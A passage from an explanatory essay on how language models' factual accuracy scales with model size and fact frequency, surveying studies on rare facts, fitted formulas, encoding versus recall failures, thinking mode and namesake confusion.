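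An even spread can also arise without deliberate sorting. When $z = 1$, drawing questions in proportion to how often each fact comes up gives nearly the same scores as the first test in the table. This may be why question sets that nobody sorted by model size can also show a log-linear trend.

### When the other assumptions fail

If capacity grows as $N^{\gamma}$ for some constant $\gamma$, instead of in proportion to size, the trend is still a line, with its slope multiplied by $\gamma$. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) derives the log-linear trend this way, from an account in which facts interfere with one another instead of filling up storage space. It gives a rough lower estimate of 0.40 for $\gamma$. It also predicts that the relationship breaks down in very small models, which produce stock phrases rather than half-remembered facts. Accuracy would then stay at its lowest level until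 the models in a family reached some minimum size.

Models also don't learn strictly in order of frequency. Lu and colleagues confirmed that frequent facts crowd out rare ones, but they found that timing matters too. A model trained on companies' longitudes and then on book authors retained 0% of the longitudes, compared with 21% for a model trained only on longitudes. A rare fact learned near the end of training may therefore survive when a more common one learned early is lost. This blurs the frequency cutoff, but if the blur is about equally wide at every frequency, the line keeps its slope and only its ends become rounded.

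The power law is the least certain of the assumptions because the evidence for it comes mostly from word frequencies, and facts could be distributed differently. If a huge number of facts shared roughly the same low frequency, larger models would use their extra capacity to store those facts before any rarer ones, and accuracy would stay almost flat until they had stored the whole group. This plateau would look like a limit, but it would end at a larger model size.

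Limited capacity and a power law can produce smooth trends even when the details of training play no role. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) proved this in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their formulas matched experiments on two collections of English text. They measured prediction error rather than answers to questions, so the result supports the general mechanism but not the 16 points.

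### Are real models actually full?

In real models, total parameters predict factual accuracy better than active parameters do, which fits well with the idea that parameters store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but lost only about a quarter of its capacity per parameter. Open-weight models of a given size have also barely improved at recalling obscure facts since 2023, as one would expect if capacity per parameter hardly depends on design.

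Real models also need parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions. If these skills take a constant share of parameters, the line moves down but keeps its slope. If they take a fixed number, small models have a smaller share left for facts, and accuracy should rise more steeply among them. Benjamin and Lawrence found similar slopes for small and large models, so there's no sign that skills take a large fixed number of parameters. Skills and facts do compete for parameters, however. When Lu and colleagues trained models to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models memorized fewer facts.

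*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with too little room to store facts must accept some false statements as true. The result applies to facts that follow no rule and are rare among the plausible alternatives. If a model stores $R$ bits per fact and accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a fraction $2^{-R}$ of the false ones. For founding years, that is about 1 wrong year in 500 with 9 bits per fact, and 1 in 32 with 5 bits. A stricter threshold for answering reduces these errors only by making the model reject some true statements too.

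None of this shows that real models run out of room. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), a small model learned 46,811 facts when trained on 50,000. It learned 86,776 when trained on 100,000, so it had room for the 3,189 it missed the first time. The paper does not establish why it missed them.

The gap looks much larger in full-sized models. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li guess from word counts that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion. Yet the model scored only 39% on Li's test, where many of the questions come from Wikidata.

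Training data probably explains much of this. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model has room for only about 0.002 bits per token. Encyclopedias and textbooks make up a small part of that text, and many of their facts appear far fewer than 100 times. The experiment with junk text shows how much these conditions can slow learning. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models that made fewer than about 35 passes through the data could hardly memorize any set of facts to the required accuracy.

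Basareh and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which larger models needed less training to memorize the same text. Larger models may therefore do better on rare facts partly because they learn faster, not just because they can store more.

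## How does the trend differ between common and rare facts?

Accuracy rises by an average of about 16 points per tenfold increase in size, but the gain varies widely between facts. Small models improve mostly on common facts. Large models already answer most questions about those, so more of their gains come from rarer ones. This pattern took a while to become clear, partly because two studies from late 2022 reached nearly opposite conclusions about rare facts.

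### Does exposure cause accuracy?

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents using entity linking, which matches each mention of a person, place or thing to a single database entry. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of *TriviaQA* questions with about 10 matching documents, and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

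Confusing questions probably don't explain the models' low scores on rare facts. Researchers checked how accurately people answered Natural Questions, another common question set, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching training documents.

The team then tested whether the relationship was causal by removing documents from the training text. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then picked 100 *TriviaQA* questions from each band of exposure, deleted every matching document, and trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

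This is good evidence that the documents themselves produce the accuracy. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. It was slightly worse in general, which may explain a little of the drop.

Collecting text from other sources may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for facts across five text collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. This may be one reason models from different developers do poorly on the same questions.

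### Two early results that seemed to conflict

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts improved steadily with model size, but too slowly to make high accuracy likely at any practical size. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models followed a log-linear trend with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on *PopQA* and found that accuracy on rare facts barely improved with model size. Overall accuracy rose with size, reaching 25% for GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters and 35% for GPT-3, but most of the gain came from questions about subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16% and the best GPT-3 model 19%.

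If that GPT-3 model had about 175 billion parameters, as its name suggests, accuracy on these questions rose by a little under 3 points per tenfold increase in size. The true gain was probably larger, because the team saved money by giving GPT-3 no solved examples, while the smaller models got 15.

The 15% also overstates how much the smallest of the three models had memorized. Some *PopQA* questions are easy to guess, especially those asking for a country, where accuracy was high even for obscure subjects. Correct guesses set a minimum score that depends little on model size, so recall of the rarest facts may have been close to zero.

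The two studies also defined rarity differently. Natural Questions mostly concerns popular subjects, so even its rare questions are about things somebody wanted to know. *PopQA* draws facts at random from Wikidata, and its least-viewed subjects are probably more obscure. The models may have been partway up the S-curve for the rare facts in Natural Questions and still near the bottom for those in *PopQA*.

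### Rare facts about famous subjects

Page views don't show which facts about a popular subject are rare. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how often facts appear in the training text. They trained models on English Wikipedia after labelling the people, places and things mentioned in it, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They divided the text into 10.5 million chunks and counted those that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. This count tracked the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model better than page views did, and better than counts of the subject or the answer alone.

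In Li's questions about institutions and places, the accuracy gap between names and founding years grows from 4 points to 26 as subjects become more prominent. Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Wikipedia editions covering the subject | Questions about names | Questions about founding years |
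| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

The last row covers only 39 questions, so the fall from 53% to 47% may be noise. The type of subject matters too. Founding years of journals were about 20 points easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns and other places were 31 points harder. Li attributes this to bibliographies repeating a journal's name alongside dates, whereas a town's founding year often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

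### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Matthew Smith and four colleagues proposed a formula for how size and frequency combine, which none of these studies gave. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones such as energy to narrow ones such as biometric voter registration.

The automated service SourceVerify then searched scholarly databases for each reference and checked its title, authors, year, venue and identifier against them. Matching details raised the reference's score, contradicted details lowered it, and details the service couldn't confirm left it unchanged. Another model, Kimi K2, gave the reference a second score for whether it was relevant to the topic. The reference's quality is the product of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1.

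As a measure of how often each topic appears in training text, the team used the number of works about it in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They fitted their formula to 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which gave 384 pairs of a model and a topic:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

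The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2$ = 0.599). Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 points. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.32 in quality, while Qwen 3 with 8 billion averaged 0.05.

### How the gap widens and then narrows

Take two of the topics, climate change, with about 1,200,000 works, and school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. For a 70-billion-parameter model and climate change, the sum inside the brackets is

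$$1.48 \times 1.85 + 0.46 \times 6.08 - 5.19 \approx 0.34,$$

and $\sigma(0.34)$ is 0.58. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, with gaps worked out before rounding.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

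Increasing model size helps more with the common topic at smaller sizes and more with the rare topic at larger sizes. From 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the common topic gains 34 points and the rare one 11. From 405 billion to 1.6 trillion, the common topic gains 10 points and the rare one 22. Testing only two sizes could therefore suggest that size mainly helps with common facts, or mainly with rare ones, depending on the sizes chosen. In the formula, the gap between the topics is widest at about 210 billion parameters, at 0.48.

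Yet the rare topic always needs about 26 times as many parameters as the common one to reach a given quality. This ratio follows from the two coefficients. Having a tenth as many works lowers a topic's sum by 0.46, and making up that loss takes $10^{0.46/1.48}$, or about two, times as many parameters. The two topics differ by 4.6 factors of ten in their number of works, so this ratio is raised to the power of 4.6. On a logarithmic size axis, the rare topic's curve is the common topic's curve shifted to the right.

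DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, offers a check on the last row because the team tested it but left it out of the fit. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but 0.43 on the rare topic, well below the predicted 0.56. The prediction extends the formula to a model four times larger than any in the fit, and to a mixture-of-experts design, and models of that design tended to score below the formula's predictions in these tests. Each topic score is also based on at most ten references, so a couple of mistakes could account for the difference.

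Across all 24 topics, V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models tested). This is consistent with V4 Pro scoring near the maximum on most topics. It also means the rural dropout topic isn't typical of its performance on narrow subjects.

### Signal and interference

To explain why extra parameters would make up for low exposure, Smith's team starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more facts than it has independent directions. Each fact can be pictured as an arrow in a space with $n$ dimensions. At most $n$ arrows can all be at right angles to one another, so if there are more facts than that, some arrows must overlap. Retrieving one fact then also brings up traces of others. For arrows pointing in random directions, the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01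 in 10,000.

Training strengthens a fact's own signal each time the fact comes up. In the simplest version of the account, the model recalls a fact seen $f$ times when

$$f^{\,b} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the signal is measured on a suitable scale and $b$ sets how fast it grows with exposure. A fact with a signal of 0.05 would be lost among the overlaps in 100 dimensions but would stand out clearly in 10,000. Larger models have more dimensions and therefore less interference, so they can recall facts with weaker signals.

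Accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to interference. If each follows a power law, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of one term for model size and one for fact frequency, as in the fitted formula. The team chose the S-curve because it conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1, and it doesn't follow from the theory.

The good fit doesn't show that interference is the mechanism, because a model that fills a limited store with the most frequent facts first would produce much the same pattern. The number of works on a topic also doesn't distinguish papers that repeat known facts from papers that add new ones to learn.

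Most references from small models are made up. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters listed an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often name a real paper but get a detail wrong, and those errors become less common as size increases.

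### Larger models recall less-cited papers

If exposure matters within a topic as well as between topics, a small model should recall only the most famous papers, and a larger one should also recall some less famous ones. Smith's team tested this by looking up the citation count of each correctly recalled paper. The median was 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

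Across ten dense models, each tenfold increase in size cut the median citation count by a little more than half. This evidence is useful because it doesn't use a topic's catalogue count as a proxy for exposure, though it uses citations as one instead. The team couldn't match about 10% of the papers to a catalogue entry. Those papers are probably obscure, so the true medians may be lower.

The study is also limited to scholarly references, which are only one kind of fact and follow a standard format that may be unusually common in training text. All the topics were in English, and all models got the same prompt. The evidence is correlational because the team could not control how often a topic appeared in any model's training text.

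Smith also co-founded SourceVerify, the study's main tool, and has a financial stake in it. The other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers and excluded Smith's ratings. In 301 ratings, SourceVerify never confirmed a fake reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some error. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, the study would overstate the gap between common and rare topics. The team published the checked references for the open models, so others can test this.

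### Slopes from the easiest questions to the most obscure

Li studied a much wider range of models and found uneven gains across seven tiers. The table gives the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in model size, fitted to 93 open-weight models.

| Tier | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

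The average of these seven slopes is 15.9, the overall figure for Li's test. Only the second tier has a slope close to it.

Part of this pattern arises because Li sorted the questions using models' own answers. If Li had sorted them at random, every tier would have had a slope of about 16.

But for questions about computer scientists, the tiers also roughly match citation counts, an outside measure of exposure. The median researcher in the third tier has 6,859 citations, and the median in the seventh has 325. The correlation between citations and tier is only about −0.5, so the slopes are better evidence that gains peak at intermediate difficulty than of the exact gains at a given level of rarity. Unlike the tiers, the measures of frequency in *Predictable Confabulations* and *PopQA* don't depend on any model's answers.

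Accuracy on the last two tiers can also rise further, despite their small slopes. Without thinking mode, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the sixth tier correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67.4%. The median score on the seventh tier is about 8%, but the best models score 22% to 28%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, and nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5.5, so its score can't extend the curve, but it does show that a language model can recall many of the facts that open-weight models mostly miss.

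### Why tests of small models miss the gains

Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the same Wikipedia text, so differences in data can't explain the results. Larger models did better on *PopQA* questions whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 chunks of the training text. For facts that appear in 1 to 100 chunks, model size had little effect.

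This is only weak support for the pessimistic reading of *PopQA*, because the largest of these models has only six times as many parameters as the smallest. If accuracy follows an S-curve as models grow, then at these sizes it would already be rising steeply for common facts but still be flat and low for rare ones. The BLOOM models, which go up to 176 billion parameters, improved on questions about rare facts, as did the models in *Predictable Confabulations*. The two sets of results are compatible if accuracy on rare facts starts to rise steeply somewhere above 1 billion parameters.

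There may be no single model size at which accuracy on rare facts starts to improve, because training matters too. The best 1-billion-parameter model from Gottesman and colleagues answered 7.4% of *PopQA* questions correctly, while OLMo 2, a model of the same size trained on far more text, answered 13.9%. Most of that difference came from rare facts.

A controlled experiment supports the idea of a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text. They varied model size and the biographies' share of the text separately, which studies of finished models cannot do. In models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when the biographies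 made up a smaller share of the text.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a matter of priorities. Training reduces a model's total prediction error, and capacity spent on biographies isn't available for web text. Suppose biographies make up a share $r$ of the training text, and storing one more bit about them reduces the error on that part by $v$. Using the bit for web text instead reduces the error there by $g(N)$, which shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. In simplified form, the biographies are worth storing only when

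$$r\,v > (1-r)\,g(N).$$

A small model uses its capacity for web text and stores almost none of the biographies. As model size increases, $g(N)$ falls, and once it is low enough, the model stores most of them. If the error on web text follows a power law in model size, so does the critical share. Gu and colleagues confirmed this relationship for the invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia.

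Limited storage capacity doesn't explain the scores near zero. If each person takes about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, 320,000 people take roughly 15 million bits. A model with 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Yet when biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model of that size recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

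That seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that longer training recovered most of the knowledge lost to junk text. The results probably differ because of the other text in the training data. Their junk text described people who mostly never appeared again, so storing it did little to improve the model's predictions. Web text is full of recurring patterns, so it competes much more strongly for the model's capacity.

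The invented biographies were all equally common, which makes the jump sharper than it would be for real facts. But Gu and colleagues' conclusion still applies: a small model's results on a narrow subject may be almost useless for predicting how a larger model will do.

A model's results can also be low and flat for reasons unrelated to rarity. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for everything they could state about 600 subjects, sorted by popularity. DeepSeek V3.2 stated 35% of the reference facts about the most obscure subjects and 47% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, stated about 9% at every level of popularity. In a separate test on a mix of subjects, a different prompt doubled Scout's share from 6.4% to 12.8%, so the model had learned facts that the usual prompt did not bring out.

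## Are the missing facts absent from the model or only hard to recall?

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to recall it. Llama 4 Scout produced twice as many facts after a change of prompt, so recall failures do happen. How often they happen matters for the effect of size, because a model may need more parameters or more training text to learn a missing fact, but may need only a better prompt or some reasoning before it answers to recall one it has learned.

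*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tried to distinguish facts that are missing from a model from facts that are only hard to recall. It defines a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the training text, and defines recall as producing an encoded fact in answer to a question.

### One fact and its ten questions

The team took its facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote ten questions about each and used web search to discard questions with more than one answer. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained.

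One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Both tests of encoding start with text from Wikipedia that gives the band's city, the year it formed and the names of the other three members, and stops just before Paterson's name. In one test, the model has to continue the text. In the other, the text is followed by a question asking for the bassist, because models trained as assistants don't always continue a text in the expected way.

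Four more questions leave out the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

The team put every question to 13 models eight times, with and without thinking mode, and an automated grader marked about 4.5 million answers. If a question $q$ gets $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect answers, its grade is

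$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests without thinking. It knows the fact if it passes all four open questions that come without a passage. Each fact can then be in one of five states.

| State | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% |
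| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The two models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them, and thinking reduced this to 11% to 12%. The figures with thinking are slightly too low, because a fact counts as known if the model can recall it in either mode, and thinking sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

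### How much of the gap comes from the pass marks?

A model needs one pass out of two to count as having encoded a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. That difference would produce a gap even if the passage were no help at all. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, and the results are independent. The shares of facts encoded and known would be

$$1 - 0.1^2 = 99\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

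These figures are close to the real ones for the strongest models. Real results aren't independent, since a model that fails one wording of a question will probably fail the other. The true distortion is therefore smaller than in this example.

GPT-5's recall failure rate depends heavily on whether the reversed questions are counted. It passed both wordings of the ordinary question for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both wordings of the reversed question for 74%. It passed all four for only about 65%. For someone who asks only in the ordinary direction, the recall failure rate is therefore 17%, about half the rate when all four are required. This is still well above the 5% of facts that GPT-5 had not encoded, so recall remains the larger problem on this set of questions.

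### Recall also improves with size

Of the 13 models, only the four Gemma 3 models have published sizes, so only they show the effect of size directly. The last two columns below are calculated from the team's figures.

| Parameters | Encoding failures | Recall failures | Recall failures as a share of both | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 13% | 6% |
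| 4 billion | 56.7% | 28.9% | 34% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 35.3% | 32.8% | 48% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 58% | 47% |

As models grew, encoding failures fell steeply, while recall failures rose and then levelled off at about a third of all facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them.

However, the last column shows that recall improved with model size. The smallest model could directly recall 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest could recall 47%. Recall failures still became more common, mainly because the larger models had encoded far more facts. The table probably understates the improvement, since the facts that only larger models encode tend to be rarer and harder to recall. From 12 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts encoded and the share recalled directly both rose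 by 12.6 points.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

The common facts in this comparison are the fifth with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and the rare facts are the fifth with the least-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the common facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the common ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Most of the rare facts it got wrong were therefore ones it could reproduce when given the passage.

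The encoding gap between rare and popular facts is small in percentage points partly because Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly all of both. Rarity still has a strong effect on encoding. The model failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an 11-fold difference, while its recall failure rate was only 2.4 times as high for rare facts. Smaller models encode fewer facts, and in them rare facts trail popular ones in encoding too. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

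Reversed questions are harder because of the order in which the text presents a fact. The Wikipedia page names Love and Money before Paterson, so training on it teaches the model to predict the bassist from the band much more than the band from the bassist. Earlier researchers called this asymmetry the reversal curse, and many took it to mean that models store facts in only one direction.

Calderon and colleagues disagree, because the difficulty disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. In that format, nine of the models did better on reversed questions than on ordinary ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The team concludes that models store the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

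I don't think the multiple-choice results show this. When the options include Love and Money, a model can check the link in the direction it learned, from the band to the bassist. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out. For the question about Paterson's band, one is Friends Again, which the question names as the other musicians' former band. Lu and colleagues found that both directions of a fact took about as much capacity as two unrelated facts, which also suggests that the reverse link may need its own storage.

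### What thinking mode recovers

In models trained to use thinking mode, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the range was 5% to 15% according to Google's summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), although the study's own table implies about 19% for GPT-5-mini. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's gap between ordinary and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

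Thinking helps even on questions with no steps to work through, such as who plays bass in a band. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching on thinking mode. Extending the filler beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

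The second reason is that related facts can help the model recall the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. In thinking mode, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then removed the statement that gave away the answer and supplied the rest of the list with thinking switched off, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

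This method is less reliable when the model invents the related facts. On *SimpleQA Verified*, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

The benefit also seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently, which looks more like varied guessing than better recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning, which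 rewards successful attempts, can improve that reasoning.

Li found much smaller gains from thinking. Across 30 pairs of models with and without it, accuracy on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* rose by an average of 2.3 points, and only 18 of the pairs improved. The changes ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thinking helped most in the third and fourth of the seven tiers and didn't help in the most obscure tier.

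Several differences between the tests help explain this. The Google study counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly in either mode, so thinking can never lower a model's score. Half of its open questions are reversed, and thinking helps most on those. Refusals also affect Li's results. Li attributes most of the losses to models declining more questions in thinking mode, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro gained partly because it declined far fewer.

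Li's harder tiers probably also contain many facts that the models never encoded, and thinking can't do much to recover those. Thinking produced no gain in the most obscure tier, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Li did not test whether the models had encoded the facts.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

The 95% to 98% figure holds only if the encoding test measures memory. A model could hardly guess Bobby Paterson's name from the passage about Love and Money, but some answers are easier to guess. For example, the answer to a question about which existing highway became most of US 1 is the Atlantic Highway, which a model could reasonably guess from a passage that mentions the east coast.

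The team told Gemini to avoid facts that a reader could guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess the answer from most passages. A stronger model might guess more often by combining the passage with other knowledge. Testing a model on passages about events after its training data ends would show how often it guesses correctly, since it could not have memorized those answers.

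In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with a much smaller hint. They gave the model the first token of the correct answer and let it finish, excluding questions with one-token answers. In 13 of 16 open-weight models, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors. The three exceptions were very small models with low accuracy. The share was no lower for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with a few billion, so as size increased, the errors that the hint could fix fell at about the same rate as the rest.

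A first token can also help a model guess. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer. To check for this, the team gave four of the models two first tokens for each question, the correct one and one from the answer to a similar question. They chose pairs to which the model had assigned about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely choices.

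The models changed their answers about equally often after either start, but they continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that models contain some information about answers they don't produce. But the preference is modest, so guessing may have contributed to many of the corrections.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, then trained a simple classifier to identify correct answers using the model's internal activity. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones 40% more often, on average, than the best method based on the model's output probabilities, and they treated this gap as hidden knowledge. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked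 the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. Ranking answers is also easier than producing them. A classifier might favour the right author because the name suits the book's language and period, even if the model hasn't stored who wrote it.

Some failures may not fit clearly into either encoding or recall. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), models organize stored facts partly by the format of the task. A model might then store a fact in a form that helps it continue a Wikipedia article but not answer a question. Calderon and colleagues would count that as a recall failure, although fixing it might require storing more information.

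### Is size still a bottleneck?

Calderon and Yona suggest that further gains in factual accuracy may come less from increasing model size or data. For the facts in their study, better encoding could add only a few points to the strongest models' scores. But the Gemma results suggest that larger models also recall more of what they encode, so increasing size may still help even when a model encodes nearly all the facts.

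The study also covers facts that are unusually easy to encode. The team chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would have some to recall. Models see Wikipedia often in training, and other websites are most likely to repeat a page's opening paragraph. Even the least-viewed pages in the study are better documented than most obscure topics. The 95% to 98% figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for facts in general.

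Li's questions about computer scientists come from research databases, and many of these researchers are far more obscure. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 59% for researchers with at least 10,000 citations but only 7% for those with fewer than 100. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name both the field and a real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

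These questions make up half of Li's fifth tier, where accuracy still rises by 22 points per tenfold increase in size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, larger models also gave more accurate scholarly references, even on narrow topics. Neither study tested whether the models had encoded the facts, so the larger models may store more of them, recall them better, or both. Either way, accuracy on facts outside Wikipedia was still rising with size among the largest open-weight models.

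## Does size help when several people or things share a name?

A model can also state a true fact about the wrong person. Wikipedia has pages for Abraham Lincoln, the US president, and Abe Lincoln, a trombonist. If a tester asks which musical instrument Abe Lincoln plays, the question is about the trombonist, so a model that answers about the president has made a mistake. But if the tester asks where Abe Lincoln was born, the question could be about either man. A grader who expects the president's birthplace would then mark a valid answer, the trombonist's birthplace, as wrong.

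Only questions like the one about the instrument can show whether size helps with shared names, and there is little direct evidence. None of the studies below tests several sizes of one model family on obscure namesakes without giving the models documents to consult. Their evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from models that are old by 2026 standards.

### Famous namesakes get in the way

The two Lincolns come from *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021). A system that always picks the most famous Lincoln will get questions about the president right without telling the two men apart, so a fair test must also ask about the less famous one. Chen and colleagues used Wikidata to build 7,330 sets of people or things that share a name, and asked only about properties that just one member of each set has.

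The tests used search systems, which look for the right Wikipedia page, rather than language models answering from memory. On questions about people, the best system found the right page 77% of the time for the most-viewed person with a shared name and 59% of the time for the others with that name. It found the right page for every question in only 36% of the sets of questions about people who share a name.

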